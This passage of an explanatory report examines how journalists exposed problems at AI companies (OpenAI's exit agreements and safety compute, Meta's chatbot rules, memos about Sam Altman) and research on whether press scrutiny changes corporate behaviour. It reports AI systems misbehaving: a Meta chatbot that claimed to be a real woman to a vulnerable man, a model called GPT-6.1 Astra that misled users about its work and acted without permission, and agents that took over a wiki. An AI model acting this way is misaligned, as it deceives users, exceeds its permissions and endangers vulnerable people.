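The release let former employees criticize OpenAI, but it also still required everyone to keep the company's confidential information secret. For example, a former employee could now call the company reckless but couldn't freely describe the unpublished test result that had led them to think so.

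OpenAI gave a fuller account in a letter to senators on July 31, 2024. It promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees except where they were mutual, according to NDTV (2024). The company also said it had sent a second message to employees in July and updated its documents. The senators had asked whether it would stop using tender offers to penalize people, but OpenAI did not answer that question and instead repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

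Those promises describe OpenAI's policy in 2024, but they don't show what people who left in 2025 or 2026 signed. The old agreements continued to hurt Altman's reputation. In June 2025, two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published a collection of documents and testimony called the *OpenAI Files*. *NDAs, Leaks, Lies & More* (Aqel, 2025) reports that the collection includes the accusation that Altman approved agreements he later said he knew nothing about. His signature justifies the word "approved", but it doesn't show whether he had read what he signed.

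Confidentiality was still causing conflict at OpenAI in October 2026. Three dismissed employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

### What the articles caused

The articles almost certainly led OpenAI to release former employees from terms they had signed. By its own account, OpenAI was already changing its exit papers, so people who left later in 2024 might have got better terms without Vox. But it announced that it would release those who had already signed only after the first article, in a statement to the reporter who was writing the second. The first article had also told current employees what they might face when they left, and Vox's sources described the reaction inside OpenAI as a firestorm. The company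 needed its current employees and may have worried more about them than about the public.

It is less clear whether Piper's reporting prompted the SEC complaint. The whistleblowers submitted it in June, after the articles, but they may already have been planning to. Kohn said only that one or more people had contacted the firm about whether the agreements were legal. On July 1 the firm sent a follow-up letter urging the SEC's chairman to investigate. It asked the agency to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report violations.

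The letter became public because Senator Charles Grassley's office gave it to *The Washington Post*. The SEC had responded to the complaint by then, according to the *Post*'s "OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say", but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman and asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, citing Piper's second article in a footnote. They also asked about tender offers, which were part of a threat the same article had described. The rest of the letter covered topics such as cybersecurity and computing power for safety research, and cited other outlets' reporting. The senators might therefore have written to OpenAI without Vox's reporting, but they would probably have asked less about its contracts.

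Grassley (2024) wrote on August 1, relying on the whistleblowers' letter and two *Washington Post* articles. He had been campaigning against restrictive confidentiality agreements for more than a decade, and he didn't cite Vox, so its influence on him was indirect at most. A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a representative from Massachusetts, quoted Piper's first article on the lifelong ban. They asked OpenAI for copies of its May and July messages to employees, and asked whether its employee handbook or its employment agreements would prevail in a conflict.

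The reporting did not prompt every improvement at OpenAI. The company told the senators about an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns, which it had introduced in March 2024, two months before the first article.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic's non-disparagement terms became public on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In mid-2024 a member wrote, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that promise. The writer published no documents and would not answer questions that might identify a source.

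Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

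McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had been perfectly clear and had forbidden them to discuss its existence. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. It would continue to honor mutual ones, as OpenAI did.

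For outsiders, the worst feature of both companies' terms was that people who had promised not to criticize the company couldn't disclose that promise. Someone reading a former employee's favorable remarks about either company couldn't tell whether that person was free to criticize it. But Anthropic's terms put much less pressure on employees. A person who refused to sign lost severance, which is extra money that companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off, and which the person had not yet earned. People who resigned from OpenAI could lose what they had already earned over years.

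Some forum members defended Anthropic's clauses as wording that lawyers put in most severance agreements. Others thought a company asking the public to trust it on safety should have noticed the problem sooner, or at least spoken up when the news about OpenAI broke.

In this case an unpaid forum member got an answer that a newspaper might have spent months pursuing. But readers could not check the original claim, and it might have remained a rumor if Anthropic had not responded. Piper's OpenAI story may also have influenced Anthropic, a company she had not written about. McCandlish did not say so, but Anthropic began removing its terms nine days after OpenAI's message to former employees.

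## What else has reporting revealed about AI companies?

Several of the people who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 had worked on its safety teams, and they knew about that work as well as their exit papers. On May 21, four days after Piper's first article, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given its best-known safety team the computing power it had publicly promised. Reporters have since learned a lot about how AI companies treat safety work, what they allow their chatbots to do and how their leaders behave. Some of these findings have stronger evidence than others, largely because of how reporters obtained them.

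### The missing computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Safety researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so even a good team may get little done without computing power.

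By mid-May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Goldman (2024) noted in Fortune the same day. Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, one unnamed member of the team gave an early account of the broken promise, saying that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the 20%. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen sources who knew the team's work all said the team never got close to 20%.

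The sources said that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

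One source pointed out that the promise was vague. Nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team after ten months. But it could then have kept the promise only by giving the remaining computing power to similar research elsewhere in the company. According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported nearly two years later that the team's share had been about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

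Researchers kept leaving OpenAI that summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He said that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the long-term safety of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, was among those who had left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what staff could publish.

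The figures are an estimate by a former employee who had left OpenAI four months earlier but still had friends there. He acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone who resigned. Some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models. In a statement that Fortune added the next day, the company said it was proud of its safety record but gave no staff numbers. It later gave none to the Future of Life Institute either, so his estimate is one of the few figures outsiders have.

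### Meta's rules for chatbots

Internal documents can prove what a company officially allowed, which former employees often can't. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described a Meta document he had obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which ran to more than 200 pages and set out for staff and contractors what chatbots could acceptably produce. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

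*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a Pulitzer Prizes page that reprints the stories, gives other examples of what Meta allowed its chatbots to say. A chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had no rule requiring accurate information. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech.

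*The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. The document Horwitz later covered listed romantic exchanges with minors as acceptable, which made it much harder to believe that the chatbots had malfunctioned.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It said it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not verify the correction.

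Horwitz's second story that day was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" told him repeatedly that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried out after dark to catch a train there, fell, and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the full transcript of the chats. Meta declined to comment on his death.

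The transcript covers one vulnerable man, so it can't show how often people believe such invitations. Meta could also point to a label reading "AI" under the chatbot's name and a warning at the top of the conversation. But four months after the man's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters, and they still offered themselves as romantic partners. They often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real. The test made it harder to dismiss the transcript as a single odd conversation, and anyone with an account could have run it.

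Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for a congressional investigation (Hawley, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). CADE, a digital policy project, reported in *Political backlash mounts as Meta revises AI safety policies* that 44 state attorneys general wrote to several AI companies about protecting children, and that Meta planned to limit teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. In September, after parents testified in the Senate about children who had died by suicide, Hawley also demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The parents' testimony may have done more than Reuters's reporting to prompt these later demands.

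The story also changed as others repeated it. CADE summarized Reuters as revealing that Meta's AI had sexually explicit conversations with underage users. Horwitz's main finding was that Meta's rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with them, which requires different evidence.

### The memos about Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and said only that he had not been "consistently candid." Within days, most of the staff rebelled and he was reinstated as chief executive. Reporters later established that Murati and Sutskever had raised questions about his suitability for the job (Fortune, 2025). But much of the written evidence stayed private until April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in *The New Yorker*.

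Farrow and Marantz spent more than a year reporting and spoke to more than 100 people, including Altman. They obtained memos that Sutskever had compiled before Altman's firing and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to Tech Brew, one of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behavior, and the first item is "Lying." Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

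In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the two reporters, Marantz said that they had found no single decisive piece of evidence but many smaller incidents that together persuaded people such as Sutskever not to trust Altman. Among the trivial ones, colleagues recalled that Altman had claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. The serious ones included the allegation that he had misled board members and executives about a product's required safety testing.

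A pattern like this is hard to prove or refute. Altman can offer an innocent explanation for each incident, and someone who already distrusts him will probably remember more incidents. The number of people who independently complained is better evidence than any one story. Farrow said most of the sources interviewed had found they could not rely on what Altman told them.

The findings about contracts and procedures are easier to assess, because they depend less on anyone's opinion of Altman's character. Amodei had wanted OpenAI's charter to require the company to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. This was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that it let Microsoft veto any merger with such a rival. Farrow and Marantz also found that the independent investigation into the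 allegations behind Altman's firing had produced no written report that outsiders could ask to see.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. Marantz said that Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position while privately negotiating for the same contract.

OpenAI disputed the importance of some findings without denying the underlying events. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI's leaders once discussed offering AGI to competing governments, including China's and Russia's, and that some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Altman told the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff," but that the company would still run safety projects. An OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like,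 a thing," when they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or anything comparable.

Altman responded at greater length a few days after publication, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "incendiary," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also wrote that he had handled the conflict with the old board badly, that his dislike of conflict had caused OpenAI great pain, and that he was sorry to people he had hurt, but he did not admit that he had lied to them.

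Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei, who wrote the documents, left to found AI companies of their own. Both now have a commercial interest in Altman's reputation. But they wrote the documents at OpenAI, before either had a rival company to promote, so the memos and notes are better evidence than an interview with either man in 2026 would be. They still record only what the two men believed, and people in an office conflict often believe the worst of each other.

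Sutskever had also answered questions about his memos under oath, in an October 2025 deposition by Elon Musk's lawyers. Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival xAI, is suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. A lawsuit can force people to answer questions and companies to hand over records that nobody would have leaked. But the lawyers choose what to ask, and a case about OpenAI's corporate structure is unlikely to reveal much about how it tests its models.

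### The canceled model

On September 28, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had canceled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

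Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that *The New York Times* also had the story.

This story differs from a leak because a senior employee explained the problem on the record. Zeff may have learned of the decision first and persuaded OpenAI to discuss it, or OpenAI may have wanted the news out. Either way, OpenAI had something to gain from talking, because customers waiting for an October release would soon have wondered where it was, and cancelling a product for safety reasons makes a company look responsible. Jain's account of the two faults is probably accurate, since OpenAI had little reason to invent defects in its own model. It is less useful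 for judging how serious the faults were, because OpenAI chose which test results to describe.

### How much can readers trust unnamed sources?

Reporters obtained these findings in five main ways, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Method | Example | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | Kokotajlo on OpenAI's safety researchers | What happened inside, and who objected | One person's partial and perhaps resentful view |
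| Leaked documents | Meta's chatbot rules | What a company wrote down or approved | The source decides which pages to leak |
| Product tests | Reuters's chats with Meta's characters | What the product does now | Reporters can miss rare failures |
| Court records | Sutskever's sworn testimony | Facts that nobody volunteered | Lawyers stick to the subject of the lawsuit |
| Company interviews | Jain on GPT-6.1 Astra | Facts that a company will confirm | The company decides what to leave out |

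In November 2025, Horwitz reported on internal documents showing that Meta had expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue to come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the estimate had wrongly included many legitimate ads. This may be true, but Meta declined to provide the corrected figure, even though a company that says it was quoted selectively can usually publish the rest.

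Unnamed sources are a bigger problem, because readers can't judge their motives or find out what else they have said. The NonZero Newsletter, a commentary on current affairs, described the *New Yorker* article as containing "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's dishonesty. But reporters often have no alternative. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, which was reasonable given OpenAI's exit agreements. If Fortune had insisted on names, it would probably have had no story beyond Leike's posts.

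Having several sources helps only if they know things independently. Suppose a claim is false, and each source has a one-in-five chance of wrongly confirming it. If six sources reached their views separately, the chance that all six would confirm it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.000064

or about 1 in 16,000. If all six heard it from the same colleague and believed it together, the chance is still one in five.

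Kahn's sources were probably somewhere in between. They knew the same team and could have compared notes, but people on the team would have seen the refusals for themselves. Five sources said the shortage had grown worse after Altman's firing and return, while one said it had plagued the team from the beginning. If they had agreed on a story in advance, they would probably have settled that difference too.

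Farrow and Marantz spent months checking damaging allegations about Altman's personal life that people in the industry often treated as common knowledge. Farrow told WNYC Studios that government officials, investors and rivals had made more than half a dozen calls to him about them. The reporters found no evidence for the most serious allegation, which appears to be false. They also found that Altman's rivals were promoting the claims, and they obtained dossiers from Musk's intermediaries, some of whom he had paid. Musk declined to be interviewed, but other intermediaries responded to some of the findings.

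So many people called about the rumor that a careless reporter could have mistaken it for a well-sourced story. Even careful reporters spent months on the false lead that they could have spent on something true. Farrow thought the rumor had also helped Altman, because weak claims about his private life distracted people from better-supported criticism of how he ran the company.

Amodei competes with Altman, but his notes about the Microsoft veto may still be entirely accurate. A rival's claim is more credible when it doesn't depend on the rival's word alone. Microsoft and OpenAI both know what their contract said, so either could have contradicted a false account of the veto. Nobody can check a rumor about someone's private life this way, which makes it easier for a competitor to use against them.

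### Why so much of it is about OpenAI

Coverage focuses heavily on OpenAI, the subject of the reports on computing power, safety departures, Altman's memos and the canceled model. Comparably deep investigations of safety work at Google DeepMind and xAI are much harder to find, and Google appears in the Meta story only because Hawley later asked it for documents.

OpenAI may receive more investigative coverage because it has behaved worse than the others, but there are other possible explanations. It has had an unusually public leadership crisis, and many of its safety researchers left within a few months of one another. Some of its most senior former employees now run competitors, and Musk's lawsuit has put internal disagreements into court records. Stories about OpenAI also attract readers because so many people use ChatGPT, which gives an editor who can afford only one long investigation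 a commercial reason to choose it.

The number of stories about a company is therefore a poor measure of its conduct. Suppose two AI companies each have ten hidden problems, and a reporter has a 30% chance of finding someone to talk about each problem at the first company but only a 5% chance at the second. On average, the public will learn of three problems at the first company and half a problem at the second. The second company would look much safer, though the only difference is that fewer people there are willing to talk. Anthropic's non-disparagement terms, which a forum member brought to light, showed that a company can escape a kind of criticism mainly because nobody has looked.

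### Failures that nobody leaks

Outside researchers, not reporters, first revealed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a German wiki (a website that its users write and edit).

Reporters on AI companies depend mostly on people who already know about a problem and object to it. Someone had to read Meta's rules, dislike them and pass them on. When agents misbehave on somebody else's website, the company's staff may not know, so reporters may have no source. The evidence is more likely to be on the website. Wikis usually keep a history of every edit, so researchers who recognize automated editing can find it without a source inside the company, though a reporter could look at the same history and notice nothing unusual.

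Reporters can test some products themselves, but this works best for common failures. If a chatbot behaves badly in half of all conversations, a reporter has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five conversations. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a reporter who tries 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance. Yet at that rate, an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

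A dishonest agent is even harder to catch. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done, so a tester who relied on its account would have missed those cases. Catching them required comparing its account with a record of its actions. OpenAI can do this for every test it runs, but an outsider may see only the finished work.

A news organization could hire specialists to do such testing. But if each task cost $1, a hypothetical figure, 30,000 tasks would cost $30,000, plus the specialists' pay. The testing might reveal one kind of failure in a model that the AI company replaces a few months later.

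## Does press scrutiny change how companies behave?

Finding a fault in an AI company's models or contracts helps the public only if someone does something about it. OpenAI began releasing former employees from their exit agreements within a week of Vox's first article, but one success can't show how often scrutiny works. Studies covering thousands of companies in other industries suggest that press coverage restrains companies, mostly when the conduct is illegal or when someone with power over the company acts on the story. It is much harder to tell whether the same is true of frontier developers.

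### Who finds corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, since many of those were probably frivolous. The companies that settled almost never admitted wrongdoing, so some of the 216 cases may have been serious mistakes rather than fraud.

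In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by the settlements and fines that followed, the media's share rose to 24%, while the auditors' and the SEC's shares fell slightly. A journalist gains more from exposing a huge fraud at a famous company than from exposing an accounting irregularity at an obscure one. Dyck and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect the media to effectively monitor smaller companies or smaller, more technical violations.

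These shares depend on how the researchers assigned credit. They read about 800 articles per case and looked for whoever had started the chain of events that brought the fraud to light. At least one researcher and a law student classified each case independently, and the researchers reclassified every case a year later. They credited the media only if the story attributed its information to nobody else, not even an unnamed employee. By this rule, credit for exposing the fraud at the energy company Enron went to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press later called the whistleblower.

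Under the same rule, employees would get the credit for much of what the public knows about AI companies. Piper's articles on OpenAI's contracts and Kahn's report on the missing computing power both relied on insiders. The 13% therefore leaves out cases in which a reporter published what an insider knew, as usually happens with AI companies.

But the rule can also give the press too much credit. If an employee secretly tips off a reporter, who then confirms the fraud from public filings, the article may mention only the filings. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. The media's 13% comes to about 20 cases. If five of them began with a hidden tip, the media's share would fall to 10% and the employees' would rise to about 20%.

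Reporters who break such stories seem to do well afterwards. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 of them with 154 journalists in similar jobs at the same outlets. Within a year, 18% of the 17 had been promoted, compared with 10% of their peers. After three years promotion rates were nearly equal, but only 6% of the 17 had moved to a worse job, compared with 26% of their peers. The main reward may therefore be job security rather than promotion. But the sample is small (6% of 17 is one person), and reporters good enough to uncover a fraud might have kept their jobs anyway.

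Employees did much worse. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In 29% of these cases the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired people for complaining internally or some had gone public in revenge. They also point out that the employees who spoke up were presumably the ones who expected to suffer least, so a typical employee may face a higher risk.

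Money seems to make employees more likely to reveal fraud. In health care, employees who reveal fraud against the government can often collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries.

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had acted on between 1987 and 2002, and separated stories that contained original analysis from those that repeated allegations from analysts, auditors or lawsuits. The press reported 75 of the frauds before the company or the SEC announced anything, but reporters' own analysis was the source for only about 10% of the 263, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). One columnist, Herb Greenberg, called the number in an advertisement selling off specialized computer equipment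 and reached a company that was quietly closing a line of business while boasting of its performance.

Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% after stories with new information and hardly moved after the others. But Miller's sample may exaggerate how much the press finds on its own. An SEC official once said, according to CJR, that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, so some frauds may be in the sample only because a reporter wrote about them. Neither Miller nor Dyck and colleagues could count undetected frauds.

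### When a newspaper closes

To find out whether the press prevents misconduct as well as exposing it, researchers need to see how companies behave when fewer reporters are watching. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter studied 33 US daily newspapers that closed between 2003 and 2015. They collected records of 26,450 violations of federal rules by 1,383 publicly traded companies. More than half concerned workplace safety, and the rest included pollution, discrimination and fraud against the government. They then matched the factories, stores and other facilities responsible to the counties that had lost a newspaper.

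Simply counting violations before and after each closure would be misleading, because violations might have risen anyway. The researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in places where nothing happened from the change in places where something did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that facilities in a county that lost its newspaper went from 100 violations in the three years before the closure to 115 in the three years after, while similar facilities elsewhere went from 100 to 110. Then the effect of the closure is

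(115 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 5 violations

This is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had the newspaper survived. Nobody can observe that directly, but Heese and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the years before a closure.

After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with facilities elsewhere. This suggests that the severity of violations increased more than their number. The extra penalties came to about $30,000 for the average affected facility, or roughly 1% of its sales. These percentages are less exact than they look, because the average facility had a violation only about once in six years. Most years therefore had no penalty, and a percentage change calculated from so many zeros depends a good deal on how the researchers treat them.

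Newspapers often close in places with a declining economy, where struggling factories might also cut corners on safety, so the economy could explain the rise in violations. To test this explanation, Heese and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took advertising from local newspapers and reached different parts of the country in different years. Its arrival made newspaper closures more likely but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law. When the researchers looked only at closures predicted by Craigslist's arrival, violations and penalties still rose. The test would fail if Craigslist came first to places where misconduct was about to rise for some other reason.

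Two further results make the local economy a less likely explanation. The increase occurred mainly in counties that had only one newspaper, and mainly at facilities owned by large companies or by companies that local papers had covered heavily. A weak economy should have affected facilities of less prominent companies in the same county too. The researchers also assigned the closures to random years 1,000 times, and the average effect was close to zero.

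The data include only violations that regulators detected and penalized, so the true increase could be larger. Suppose facilities commit 100 violations before a newspaper closes and 120 after, but regulators catch 45% of them instead of 50% because they no longer get leads from the newspaper. The official count would rise from 50 to 54, an increase of 8%, although violations rose by 20%. The data could also overstate the increase if regulators inspect more often after a closure. Heese and colleagues checked this for workplace safety inspections and found no significant change. They also found that releases of toxic chemicals rose by about 18% after a closure. Such releases aren't always illegal, but the figure doesn't depend on a regulator imposing a penalty.

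One of the researchers told Good Jobs First, which runs the database of violations, that nobody else seemed to take over the newspaper's role, at least in the short term. *When Spotlights Fade*, a study of about 950,000 financial advisors, also found that misconduct increased after local newspapers closed. Advisors became less likely to lose their jobs over misconduct, so publicity may work partly by pushing employers to act on what they already know.

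The press may influence companies' voluntary actions less uniformly. In *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, Lee, Wu and Bednar (2026) studied how the decline of local newspapers between 1996 and 2014 affected companies' work on social and environmental causes, and found that companies' responses varied. Much of what the public wants from frontier developers, such as more safety research than the law requires, is also voluntary.

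### Stories that somebody could act on

In 2005 and 2006, *The Wall Street Journal* named companies that had probably backdated stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. Some companies falsely dated their grants to an earlier day, when the shares were cheaper, which made the options more valuable. The *Journal*'s investigation built on a 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor, according to the Tippie College of Business (2021) at the University of Iowa.

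Companies that backdated options might have been sued even without press coverage. To account for this, *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (Donelson, Kartapanis and Yust, 2021) uses the pattern of grants and share prices to estimate how likely each company was to have backdated. It then compares the companies that the *Journal* named with others that looked just as suspicious. Being named raised the chance of a lawsuit in the same quarter by 45 percentage points. Share prices also fell by about 6% over the week around an article.

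The newspaper's interpretation of the facts also mattered. The *Journal* described some suspicious grants as executives taking advantage of low share prices after the September 11 attacks, rather than as backdating. Shareholders were less likely to sue those companies for backdating, even though their grants looked about as suspicious as the others. Donelson and colleagues infer that lawyers deferred to the newspaper's judgment of what was legally dubious. This gives reporters a lot of influence, which would be harmful if they were wrong.

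Coverage can also change how companies behave where courts are less help. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied Russian companies that mistreated their shareholders between 1999 and 2002. An investment fund lobbied British and American newspapers to write about these abuses, and companies were more likely to reverse those that received coverage. Newspapers might have picked abuses that companies were about to reverse anyway, so the researchers used the shares the fund already owned at the start of the period to predict which companies would get coverage. They still found an effect, though the fund may also have put pressure on those companies in other ways, which could explain part of it. Heese and colleagues summarize the results as showing that publicity put pressure on regulators as well as on the companies.

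Executives' pay is a useful contrast because it attracts a lot of criticism but is usually legal. In *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*, Core, Guay and Larcker (2008) collected more than 11,000 articles about chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002. After allowing for *mean reversion*, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more typical ones, they found no evidence that negative coverage reduced pay. Criticized executives were also no more likely to lose their jobs. The pay of executives who received more negative coverage did grow more slowly afterwards, but reporters tend to write about executives after an unusually good year, which is normally followed by a more ordinary one. If one executive's pay falls from $20 million to $12 million after bad publicity, and another's falls by the same amount without any, the publicity probably had no effect.

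Core and colleagues measured criticism with a computer program that searched for phrases such as "excess pay". In a check against human readers, the program identified only 54% of the negative articles, and errors like these make a real effect harder to find. The researchers also suggest three reasons why coverage might not have lowered pay. Boards that overpay may be badly run and ignore outsiders, executives can dismiss the criticism as sensationalism, or boards may have already held pay down because they feared bad publicity. In the third case, the press would have influenced pay, but the data wouldn't show it.

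Reporters also missed some of the most extreme cases. The chief executive of Brocade Communications had the most excess pay in the sample in 2001, with a package worth about $370 million, but received no negative coverage of it the next year. He later faced accusations of backdating options.

The results most likely differ because a story about backdating gave lawyers a case to bring, while a story about high pay usually gave nobody outside the company any new power over it. Another possibility is that companies fight harder to protect their chief executive's pay than to protect a safety shortcut at one factory. Either explanation would make it hard for the press to change how a powerful founder runs an AI company.

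### How publicity could affect a frontier developer

Suppose a company can gain g from something it would prefer to keep hidden. If it cares only about money, publicity will deter it when

q × L > g

where q is the chance that the conduct becomes public and L is what the company would then lose. Reporters mainly raise q. How large L is depends on customers, employees, investors and officials.

In a hypothetical example, a company gains $10 million by skipping a safety test but loses $100 million if the public finds out. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, so the company skips the test. If better reporting raises the chance to 15%, the expected loss is $15 million, so the company does the test. But if exposure would lose it only $20 million, because skipping the test broke no rule and few customers cared, the expected loss is $3 million even with better reporting,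 and the company still skips the test.

Customers probably put little pressure on frontier developers in most cases. Users can switch chatbots fairly easily, but they have little reason to do so over a company's mistreatment of former employees if its chatbot works as well as before. Leaving would be a small sacrifice with a negligible effect on the company, so rational apathy applies to punishing a company as well as to checking on it. Stories about harm to users should have more effect. Parents may well keep their children away from Meta's chatbots after reading what the company's rules allowed.

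Employees and recruits have more power. Relatively few people can build the most capable models, competitors want to hire them, and losing a few can set back a project. This may be why OpenAI backed down so quickly on exit agreements that threatened its staff's equity. A story about harm to outsiders gives employees a moral reason to object but not a financial one. Those with a lot of equity also have a reason to stay quiet, because they would lose money if the company did badly.

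Publicity can also affect executives personally. Core and colleagues cite Dyck and Zingales's argument that bad coverage can hurt managers' and directors' future job prospects and their standing in their communities. Embarrassment may have made Altman act faster on OpenAI's exit agreements, which the company could change without losing much, but it is less likely to persuade a chief executive to give up some control.

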